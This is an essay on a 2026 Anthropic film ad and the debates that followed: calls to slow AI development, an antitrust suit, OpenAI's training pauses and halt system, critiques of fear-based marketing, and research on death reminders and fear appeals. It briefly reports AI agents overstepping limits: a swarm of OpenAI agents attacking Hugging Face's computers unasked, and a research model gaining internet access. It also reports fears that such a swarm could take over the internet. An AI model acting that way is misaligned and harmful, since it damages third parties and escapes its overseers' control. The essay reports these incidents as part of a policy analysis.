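On 28 July, less than three weeks after the film's release, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government, in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", to help build the tools for a slowdown. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories requested brakes that might be needed later, but didn't commit to slowing down.

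### Amodei's call to slow down and the lawsuit

On 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet.

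His first reason sounds much like the threshold in Anthropic's own policy, although "drastically faster" is imprecise. The day before the film, Anthropic had clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools were speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing.

Amodei said that talk of a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now he thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By "pacing" he meant giving companies time to make each model safe while training continued, and he set out three steps:

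- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the access of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Only the first step was a promise. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match it. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with evaluators who can inspect and report but cannot stop anything.

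The second step may break antitrust law, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back a product. Amodei therefore wanted a waiver from the American government. Altman replied that OpenAI would not wait for one. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that both remarks soon became evidence in court.

On 18 September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in federal court in California. They claim the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make paid subscriptions worth less. Vanderpool (2026) summarises the complaint, which relies on the chief executives' same-day public replies to Amodei's essay and the employees' July statement. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the harm to subscribers as potential.

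The plaintiffs will need to show that there was an agreement. According to a legal analysis in Lawfare, this is the key element of such a case, so a company that pauses by itself, even under public pressure, raises little antitrust concern. Publicly welcoming a competitor's essay looks more like having the same opinion than making a deal. But such a lawsuit becomes stronger as the companies get closer to the joint, binding slowdown that Anthropic says would work best.

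Others were suspicious of the request for a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it "a ruse", and according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration saw it as an attempt to keep competitors out. Their suspicion is reasonable, since a pact among today's leading companies could easily protect their lead. But a waiver could also be limited to agreements on safety limits, with a regulator present at the discussions. Even then, an American waiver could do nothing to bring in Chinese companies.

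### OpenAI's pauses and the White House accord

OpenAI did pause some of its work. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026) that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries things and is rewarded for success. A bigger pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, when OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

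OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's second pause. OpenAI has since built a central system that can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This is the closest thing to a literal brake announced in 2026. But OpenAI's own staff control it, and OpenAI decided when to end both pauses. The pauses show that a leading company can stop for two weeks, but not that anyone could make it stop for longer.

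The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, and that the accord's commitments are voluntary. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

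These are promises, and their dates make them easier to check than most. An auditor might find that a company needs to brake, but the accord doesn't give the government the legal power to make it do so.

### The delay and the proposals of 30 November

Anthropic's own slowdown came on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had put off training its next-generation model by at least six weeks. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned settings a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security, after moving dozens in the months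 before.

Press reports differed on what Anthropic had paused. Nolan described a delay in training, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. These are different because a company can keep a model from its customers and still use it to build the next one. Nolan's account is probably the better one, since the forecaster Eli Lifland also understood the announcement to mean a delay in training.

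Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. His group, the AI Futures Project, has a model of how AI research speeds itself up. In that model, putting off one large training run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low, and any such forecast involves a lot of guesswork, but a six-week delay in training clearly does not delay AI as a whole by six weeks.

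Anthropic also promised to try waiting 14 days before using a significantly more powerful new model to help develop the next one. Lifland thought this mattered more than the training delay. He estimated that if Anthropic continued the practice, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

The accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposed a law that would go much further. It would include risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. The government could block a model's training, internal use, or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Although it is only a proposal, this last part answers the film's question most directly, because it would give somebody outside the industry the power to stop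 a model, even before it is finished.

On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. This was also a proposal, and it named no one with the power to enforce the limits.

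A limit also needs a unit of measurement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely next words.

Jared Kaplan, another of Anthropic's founders, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit based on perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. Kaplan's objection is a good one. He offered to help design a limit, but this did not commit Anthropic to accepting one.

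### Whether stopping alone would help

The critics' main complaint is that Anthropic asks who will hit the brakes while speeding up AI development itself. Much of their evidence comes from Anthropic, which reported in the June statement that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code it added to its own systems, and that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic admits that the eightfold figure overstates the gain in productivity, but the median estimate among 130 of its research staff was that AI had multiplied their output by about four. The faster Anthropic develops AI, the less time anyone has to build the checks that it says a pause would need.

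In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he was not worried enough to delay selling shares. Karpf also doubts the evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Banks admit those supervisors because the government makes them. Evaluators whom a company lets in voluntarily may hope to work there later for a much higher salary.

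On the day the shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, according to Nolan. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned in September, spoke to them. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

Anthropic wrote in June that one company could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" than a joint pause because it would mainly change who was in front. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also believes a careful company at the front can make others more careful, because they compete with it for staff and customers. Altman's quick promise to match the evaluators is some evidence for this.

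But Amodei concedes that a company in the lead also speeds up the whole field. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic therefore draws its competitors into two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence. If even the best safety practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the safer practices aren't worth the faster race to superintelligence. Every leading company can also say that its rivals would carry on without it, and none of them will stop if they all act on that reasoning.

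Anthropic's reply is a much stronger argument against stopping for good than against a delay of a few months, particularly by a company at the front. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would probably carry on, and the world would lose one of the more worried developers. But Anthropic has now shown that it thinks it can manage a delay of at least six weeks. Its shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, so investors did not seem to expect much harm, though they may have thought the delay too short to matter.

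Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, but he accepts part of Anthropic's argument. If China refused an international deal and seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume research as slowly as they could without losing the race. He disagrees with Amodei mostly about what to try first and how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. He expects that to take many years, longer than America's lead over China.

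EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by that date, in the same month that it decides whether to extend its delay. That decision will be a harder test of its willingness to slow down alone if a competitor has released a stronger model by then.

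## Whether warning about AI is a way of selling it

Many critics suspect that an AI company that warns people about AI is also selling it to them. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, gives the clearest version of the argument. Michael Serazio chairs the communication department at Boston College, and his essay came out in *Fortune* on 9 October, three months after the film. His reasoning has three steps:

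1. A technology that could end civilisation must be extremely powerful.
2. Customers want to use powerful technology, and investors want to own it.
3. A company that warns that its technology could end civilisation is therefore advertising it.

Serazio jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf." More seriously, he argues that AI is enormously expensive and its business model is still speculative, so the companies need investors to believe that they are selling the most powerful technology in history. Warning that the technology could cause extinction makes it sound that powerful.

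Serazio doesn't accuse anyone of lying. Jacob Coxon had said that his warning on leaving Anthropic was not a marketing stunt, and Serazio replies that a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising". In his view, the warnings of Coxon and Dario Amodei help to sell AI whether or not they intend it. The argument is hard to refute, since even proof that Amodei is sincere wouldn't contradict it. It is also a milder criticism than it first appears, because a warning can be true even if it helps sell something, as when a smoke alarm company warns people about house fires. Anthropic's position is stranger because it sells the thing it warns about, so its customers have to believe both that AI is dangerous and that Claude is safe enough to use.

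Serazio points out that the alarm is not new. In March 2023 Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others signed an open letter calling for a moratorium on more powerful AI systems. Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI since then, so the alarm clearly didn't deter them. It is much harder to show that the alarm attracted investment, because AI also became far more useful in those years, which would have attracted money without any talk of extinction.

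Serazio has also studied more than seventy recent AI commercials and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. In other ads he mentions, AI organises a book club, writes a child's fan letter and handles a eulogy. He argues that because AI is by definition artificial, companies have to make it seem authentic enough for such personal jobs. He doesn't mention Anthropic's film when he argues that doom sells AI, and the commercials he does discuss fit that argument rather poorly. If doom sold AI to ordinary people, companies would presumably have used it in their advertisements, but they mostly offered help with chores. Perhaps companies aim the warnings at investors and offer everyone else help with chores. Anthropic's film doesn't fit that division either, because it is a commercial that contains a warning.

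### Whether danger sells

Danger and usefulness often have little to do with each other. A new plague could end civilisation, but nobody would want to buy it. AI fits Serazio's argument better, because people who worry about losing control of it mostly worry that it will be good at planning, persuading and writing software, which are abilities customers pay for.

An AI system that could wipe out civilisation would be capable enough to handle a company's emails, but customers also need a product that does what they ask. The fear of losing control of AI is a fear that it might not follow its owner's instructions, which a bank choosing software for its accounts would not see as a selling point. Investors have more reason to be impressed, since they would own a share of whatever the technology earns.

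The economics blogger Noah Smith thinks the warnings are just bad salesmanship. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (2026), he imagines a salesman for the Cursed Microwave, which cooks food perfectly but paralyses its owners, so that they can never work again. The salesman adds that the company puts the chance of a much worse radiation problem at between 2 and 25%. The joke works because the customer is also the victim, whereas with AI they are often different people. "Our product will make you economically useless" is a terrible pitch to a worker, but an employer might hear it as an offer to cut the wage bill.

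For some viewers, that makes the film's line about AI taking almost all of the jobs a better advertisement than the cemetery shot. There is no sign that Anthropic chose the line for that reason, since job loss was the leading fear in its own survey. Anthropic's own wording comes closest to Serazio's argument in the announcement, when the company asks people where "one of the most powerful technologies in human history" might take them next.

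OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, doesn't seem to think that fear sells. In an April 2026 memo, its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff that Anthropic had built its story on fear, restriction and the belief that a small elite should control AI, and that OpenAI's positive message would win over time. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes the memo and gives the companies' latest reported revenue as $30 billion a year for Anthropic and $25 billion for OpenAI, though Dresser claimed that Anthropic's accounting inflated its figure by about $8 billion. Anthropic was evidently selling a great deal of AI despite its gloomier message. It might have sold just as much, or more, with a cheerful one, because businesses also buy Claude for how well it writes code.

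The argument also doesn't explain why Anthropic in particular would pay for the warning. If fear of AI makes AI look powerful, it makes ChatGPT look powerful too, and OpenAI benefits without paying for the ad. To gain an advantage over its competitors, Anthropic also has to persuade people that it is more careful than they are.

### Posing as the good guys

Landymore makes this accusation, writing that Anthropic is "putting on its most concerned face" to convince people that it is the good guy of the industry. He calls the story of its founders leaving OpenAI over safety part of the company's "mythology". The Ukrainian site InternetUA, in its version of a TechCrunch report, says the ad uses a familiar marketing technique, in which a brand admits the harm its industry does in order to look like the company best able to prevent it. The report adds that this time the technique seems to have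 backfired, mainly because of the cemetery shot.

The technique is fine if the company really is better. Volvo sold cars for decades on their safety, and its customers didn't blame it for the danger of car crashes. They could also look up the cars' crash-test results. Landymore's charge is damaging only if Anthropic is less careful than it looks, and the film doesn't help viewers find out whether that is true.

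A large group of critics say that it is less careful. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organised and published on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". Its odd mixture of signatories includes Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who thinks that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Soares and many other signatories complain that Anthropic describes the danger accurately and then adds to it.

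Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI but notes on his profile that his posts give his own views, has a different objection. He believes the danger is real and objects to a company making it part of its image. He has made a related complaint about effective altruists, whose movement has done much to fund work on AI risk, saying they are too strategic about how they spin things when they should plainly report what they think.

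The objection is a good one because the damage would extend beyond Anthropic. If people come to associate the danger with one company's brand, those who dislike the company have a reason to dismiss the danger, and even scientists with nothing to sell start to sound as if they are advertising. Coxon evidently expected this, since he felt the need to deny that his resignation was a stunt. But a research institute can't buy advertising time during a World Cup quarter-final. If the danger is real, somebody has to warn the people who don't read essays, and most of those who can afford to are AI companies.

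Jeff Beer writes in Fast Company Middle East that any AI company faces a Catch-22 when it advertises, because a fun ad trivialises the serious issues and a very serious one draws accusations of being disingenuous. He says Anthropic has made this worse for itself. Its Super Bowl ads and its March lawsuit against the Trump administration, which had labelled it a supply chain risk, made it look like the good guy, and people now judge whatever it broadcasts by that standard. Anthropic is at least partly aware of the risk, since Nolan found that its prospectus lists Amodei's reputation as a risk factor.

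Beer proposes that the companies change their behavior before their messaging. He takes the idea from the investor Mark Cuban, who wrote on 25 June that it was too late to explain the benefits of AI and that the companies should tour the towns that might lose jobs and help them. Beer then remarks that such a tour "might even make for a great ad", which rather undercuts his proposal, because a good deed that a company films is also advertising.

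He slightly overstates the dilemma. A serious advertisement is easiest to call insincere when it makes no claims anyone can check. Anthropic could have used some of the ad's 90 seconds to say who in the company can stop a model and under what circumstances. This would have been duller than showing a burning house, but viewers could have held the company to it.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, complained in June about this lack of commitment. He coined the term "doom trolling" for companies that, as Moneywise quotes him, "solemnly describe the harms that their models will cause, while acting helpless". The question about the brakes is a fair example, since Anthropic could slow its own work. But a month before the film, Anthropic had asked Congress for a law that would let the government block dangerous models.

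### The airlines and Amodei's reply

Gioino thinks that the warnings sell to some people and repel others. She draws a comparison with airlines, which learned to keep any hint of a crash out of their advertising. She says they moved the subject of safety into the briefing that passengers have to sit through before take-off, and have spent years turning even that into short films and songs. She also cites the linguist George Lakoff's book *Don't Think of an Elephant* (2004), whose title is an instruction that nobody can follow. In the same way, she argues, when Amodei keeps linking Anthropic with safety, people hear that AI is unsafe.

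Lakoff's point applies better to Anthropic's 2025 billboard, "AI that you can trust", than to the film. The billboard was a reassurance, and a reassurance can cause the worry it is meant to remove. The film was not meant to keep people from thinking about the danger, so if it backfired, it did so by showing them something frightening.

The airlines also had an advantage that AI companies lack. Governments certify aircraft, license pilots and investigate crashes, and the safety briefing exists because the law requires it. An airline doesn't need to talk about safety because passengers assume that somebody else is checking. If an American AI company had stopped talking about safety in July 2026, people would have had much less outside oversight to rely on.

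Gioino's distinction between corporate buyers and the public is more useful than the comparison. She reports that Anthropic's emphasis on safety has reassured corporate buyers that its models are less risky than its competitors'. If so, because Anthropic earns most of its money from companies, the warnings could help its business while worsening the public's opinion of AI. But advertising during a World Cup match is an expensive way to reach corporate buyers, most of whom had presumably already heard about Anthropic's emphasis on safety.

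In the August post that Willison (2026) reproduced, Amodei blamed the public's dislike of AI more on a long-standing "crisis of trust" than on warnings, and doubted that a glitzy, positive campaign would cure it. He thought a better criticism was that AI companies, including Anthropic, had not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world. "That is totally on us," he wrote, and he said people should be making that criticism "instead of all this stuff about messaging and marketing".

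Anthropic's own survey gives him some support. Americans trusted the federal government with decisions about AI hardly more than they trusted AI companies, even though the government has not spent the past decade warning that something it makes might kill people. But the survey doesn't show what caused the distrust. Finding out would require comparing people who had heard the warnings with similar people who had not.

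Platformer's column, published four months before Amodei's post, puts more of the responsibility on the industry. It argues that AI developers helped create the public's disdain for AI by saying for years that it was imminent and dangerous, and that they shouldn't be surprised when the public believes them. The columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, directs this criticism mainly at Sam Altman, who had just asked everyone to tone down the rhetoric after a man threw a petrol bomb at his house. Gizmodo was harsher about the same episode, calling the industry's early warnings "as much a sales tactic as they were an earnest prediction" and noting that executives had described the danger to Congress while selling AI to the government.

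Amodei and Platformer can both be partly right. People who already distrusted technology companies would be quick to believe the worst about a new technology, especially when its makers warned them of it.

The first half of the film fits Amodei's view, since it isn't glitzy. But if people will only trust AI companies once AI has cured diseases, as he argued, then a gloomy advertisement is no more useful than a cheerful one, and the money for the airtime would have been better spent on research. Anthropic could answer that it made the film to collect questions and report on what it did about them, which is a modest way of delivering something. That would be a good answer if the reports linking its actions to people's questions had appeared.

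Amodei also has an interest in his conclusion, because if warnings did cause much of the distrust, he would be one of the people most responsible for it. According to Gioino, Amodei pointed out in the post that he had written one major essay on AI's benefits and one on its risks.

### Separating a warning from a sales pitch

Outsiders cannot directly observe the motives of Anthropic's executives, but some behaviour is easier to explain if a warning is sincere. People who warned about AI before they had any to sell were probably not trying to sell it. A company that believes its warnings should also be willing to lose money because of them, and such a loss is better evidence of sincerity if the company did not expect it to become public.

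The warnings are much older than the products. Musk said in 2014 that "we are summoning the demon", and Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". ChatGPT came out in 2022, so neither man invented the danger to sell a chatbot. But they co-founded OpenAI at the end of 2015, and the fear that a less careful company would build superhuman AI first helped them attract money and researchers.

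Amodei also took AI safety seriously five years before Anthropic existed. In 2016, while working at Google, he was a lead author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a research paper on how to prevent accidents such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because it hadn't been told not to. The paper deliberately avoided extreme scenarios, so it isn't evidence that he feared extinction at the time.

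The best evidence that Anthropic has given up sales also dates from before most people had heard of the company. It had a working version of Claude in 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI then took the consumer market, and Anthropic has never caught up in it. Nobody knew in 2022 how popular a chatbot would be, so Anthropic didn't knowingly give up a fortune. It made the decision public in March 2023, just as it began selling Claude. But the decision brought Anthropic no publicity when it was made, unlike most of the company's later sacrifices.

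In April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, because it was unusually good at breaking into computers. This limited sales but also publicised the model as too powerful for general release, which makes it a clear example of Serazio's argument. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure of the practical gain in finding them. The warning therefore had substance, but Anthropic limited sales only briefly, putting a model of the same class on general sale in June with added safeguards.

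Other decisions by Anthropic have also brought it both losses and benefits. It lost government business when it refused to loosen its safeguards for the Pentagon, but Claude became the most downloaded app in America during the dispute. It gives up income by promising to keep advertisements out of Claude, but Fortune (2026) reports that the marketing professor Scott Galloway saw the promise as a classic brand strategy. None of this proves that the company was acting for show. The Pentagon's blacklisting was a serious threat, and Anthropic could not have known that the public would take its side.

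Other parts of the record count against Anthropic. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the Center for AI Safety's case that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026, lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, and told investors that self-improving AI is a core advantage of the company while telling everyone else that it is a danger. The lobbying charge is incomplete. In 2024 Anthropic asked for changes that weakened SB 1047, a Californian safety bill, then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The following year it endorsed a milder Californian law, SB 53. According to Platformer, OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047 and tried to weaken the European Union's AI Act, even though Altman had been warning about extinction since before Anthropic was founded.

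The charge about self-improvement is more serious. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan is to get AI to improve itself, and that the company says it will lose to its rivals if this fails. A company that was frightened of self-improving AI would be reluctant to stake its future on it. Anthropic's explanation, that somebody else would otherwise get there first, is consistent with both sincere fear and a simple desire to win.

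The prospectus also fits poorly with Serazio's argument. If Anthropic used the fear of extinction to raise money, it would have had good reason to emphasize that fear there. Instead, as Mowshowitz complained, it played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. It promoted the power of AI to investors and discussed the danger mostly in the list of risks. One would expect this if Anthropic's bankers thought that talk of doom discouraged investors.

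Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Mowshowitz had earlier read the prospectus as saying that the company would not slow down alone. The delay is one of the few sacrifices Anthropic has made as a public company, and its share price went up.

The film is weak evidence of motive, because a company that feared AI and wanted the public to think about it could have made the same advertisement as one that wanted to look worried to win contracts. The people involved may also have wanted different things. Mother presumably wanted another memorable campaign, Anthropic's marketers better recognition of Claude, and the speakers a chance to say what was on their minds.

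Even a completely honest account from Amodei might not settle the question. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". An executive who believes the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead can see every sale of Claude as a contribution to safety, and would not have to choose between warning people and selling to them. The notes that Mother and Anthropic exchanged while choosing the photographs might show what effect they hoped the gravestones would have, but neither company appears to have published any.

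## What research says about showing death and danger to persuade

The commentator Brian Roemmele claimed that the film's gravestones manipulate viewers through mortality salience, the psychologists' term for being reminded of one's own death, and called this one of the most robust findings in social psychology. That description would have been fair in 2010 but is now badly out of date.

### Reminders of death

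Mortality salience, the awareness of one's own death, is central to terror management theory, which the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s. Arendsen, Brugman and colleagues (2025) explain the theory in *Terror Management Theory in the Consumer Domain*. People want to go on living, so knowing that they will die makes them anxious. They manage this anxiety by believing in something that gives life meaning, such as a religion or a nation, and by feeling that they live up to its standards. A reminder of death should therefore strengthen their attachment to their beliefs and groups.

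In a typical experiment, half the participants write briefly about how the thought of their own death makes them feel and what will happen to them when they die, while the other half write about something else, such as dental pain or watching television. Everyone then spends a few minutes on an unrelated task. The delay matters because, in *Memento Mori*'s version of the theory, people first push conscious thoughts of death away and defend their worldview only once those thoughts have become unconscious. American participants might then read one essay that praises the United States and another that criticises it. If the theory is right, those who wrote about death will favour the patriotic essay by a wider margin than those who didn't.

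Psychologists usually report the size of such an effect in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers normally vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. In 2010 Brian Burke and colleagues combined the results of 277 experiments on mortality salience and found an average effect of 0.82. The size of the effect and the number of experiments made the finding look robust.

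Richard Klein and colleagues then repeated the essay experiment with more than 2,000 people in 21 laboratories and published the results in 2022. They found an effect of 0.07, with a margin of error from −0.03 to 0.17, so the true effect could easily be zero. According to the Center for Open Science's *Many Labs 4*, the team wanted to know whether replications fail because the people running them lack expertise. Some laboratories therefore followed a protocol developed with the original authors and others used one the replicators had designed themselves, but the effect didn't appear under either.

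Defenders of the theory replied with a reanalysis, mentioned by Arendsen and colleagues, that left out the laboratories with too few participants and found a small effect. But other researchers ran the analysis in many ways, varying which laboratories and participants they counted, and Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* reports that most versions gave evidence against the effect.

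Later tests have mostly had similar results. In *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, Sætrevik and Sjåstad (2022) looked for an increase in patriotism among 101 Norwegians and then among 784 Americans, and found none. They had preregistered their predictions and methods, or recorded them in advance, which makes it harder to search for a favourable result afterwards.

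In a *Registered Replication Report* with 3,447 people in 22 laboratories, Rife and colleagues (2025) confirmed a more basic claim, that reminding people of death makes them think about death. The effect was stronger without a delay. This does not show that such thoughts change anyone's opinions.

The most thorough review of the older evidence is *Managing the terror of publication bias*, in which Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) examined between 643 and 825 studies, depending on the analysis. Their statistical methods often gave conflicting results. They concluded that some of the studies probably detected a real effect but that many individual findings may be spurious. They advised researchers planning new experiments to expect a correlation of 0.18, or about 0.37 standard deviations, which is less than half of Burke's average.

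The typical group in the older experiments had only about 28 people. An experiment that small would detect an effect of 0.37 roughly a quarter of the time, so hundreds of published successes suggest that a great many failures were never published. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) goes further, arguing that the same data contain no credible evidence for the theory because nobody can tell which positive results are real. It makes an exception for 15 unusually strong results, but warns that errors or fraud could also have produced those. It disagrees with Chen and colleagues about whether the effect is small and unreliable or doesn't exist, but both views contradict Roemmele's claim that the effect is robust.

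Experiments on shopping are more relevant to the film than experiments on patriotic essays. Arendsen and colleagues pooled 125 results on how reminders of death affect what people want to buy, keep or give away, and found a small average effect of 0.21. Of the 28 experiments they reviewed on advertisements, brands and products, 11 showed at least part of the expected effect, 14 showed none and 3 showed the opposite.

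In three of the successful experiments, Enny Das of Radboud University and colleagues found that advertisements evoking death made people more willing to buy the product. These experiments are the best support for Roemmele. The magazine Pacific Standard quotes the team as saying that this might be an "extremely effective (although perhaps not highly ethical) marketing tool". None of the large replications tested shopping, so they don't directly refute this finding, but they are a good reason for somebody else to repeat it.

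Even if the effect is real, it is hard to see how it would help Anthropic. Terror management researchers expect people who have just thought about death to prefer domestic products to foreign ones and old products to new ones. Claude is American but very new. They also expect people to hold on to what they already believe, and few Americans in Anthropic's own survey trusted AI companies.

Another problem for Roemmele's claim is that viewers saw somebody else's graves for perhaps half a second, while participants in the standard experiment spend several minutes writing about their own deaths. Some experiments flashed the word "death" too quickly for anyone to read it, and PsyPost's *How thinking about death can lead to a good life* (2012) claims that just walking past a cemetery may make people more helpful. Defenders of the theory could cite these findings, but they come from the same period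 as the ones that later failed to replicate. There is no good evidence that the cemetery shot manipulated viewers, though it may well have made some of them think of death.

### Fear and what to do about it

Psychologists have better evidence about fear appeals, messages that try to persuade by showing a danger. In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) combined 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Some participants saw a frightening message, perhaps about smoking or dangerous driving, and the others saw a milder message or none. On average, the first group's attitudes, intentions and behaviour were 0.29 standard deviations closer to what the message recommended. This means a randomly chosen person from the first group would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen person from the second about 58% of the time.

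Messages worked better when they told people what they could do, with an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for messages that didn't. Tannenbaum and colleagues counted two kinds of reassurance: that people can take the recommended action, and that it will protect them. A condom campaign, for example, can say both that condoms are easy to use and that they greatly reduce the risk of HIV.

The usual explanation is that frightened people have a reason to follow advice if they think it would get them out of danger. If they see no way out, they can still get rid of the fear by looking away or deciding that the message is ridiculous. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages without advice were less persuasive, but they found little sign that such messages backfire in this way on average.

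Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) were less optimistic. Their review, *Threatening communication*, included only the six experiments they found that had varied both the threat and the advice and had measured what people did. In those, a threat changed behaviour only when people had good reason to think they could do something about it. Six studies is very few, but the larger analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues gives the result some support. In that analysis, messages stressing how bad a danger is, without stressing the audience's own risk, changed attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour.

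The film gives viewers very little to do. Neither half shows how someone worried about the brakes could help apply them. Through the film's title and the accompanying website, Anthropic invites viewers only to ask a question.

Sending Anthropic a question is easy, and viewers only have to do it once. That matters because Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals work about twice as well for one-time actions as for repeated ones. But nothing in the film explains how sending a question would make anyone safer. Anthropic would have done better to suggest that viewers write to Congress in support of the law on dangerous models that it had proposed in June. That would have made the film more political, and perhaps more annoying to people watching the football, but it would have given frightened viewers something to do about the danger.

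In the same research, very frightening messages were no more persuasive than moderately frightening ones in the 21 samples that allowed a comparison. The film already has a burning house and voices worrying about control and mass unemployment, so adding the cemetery shot may not have made it more persuasive. Eighty-nine of the samples had seen messages that mentioned death, but mentioning it did not make fear appeals more or less effective in the ways that terror management theory predicts.

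Most of this evidence comes from health campaigns. Researchers measure whether people come to dislike smoking or agree to a vaccination, but they rarely ask what people think of whoever paid for the message. Unlike the film, these campaigns don't usually come from companies that sell what they are warning about. Fear appeals could therefore work well in general and still be a poor way for an AI company to improve its reputation.

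### Experiments on warnings about AI

None of the research on death reminders, fear appeals or AI warnings tested Anthropic's film. The experiments on AI warnings are the closest comparison because they concern the same danger.

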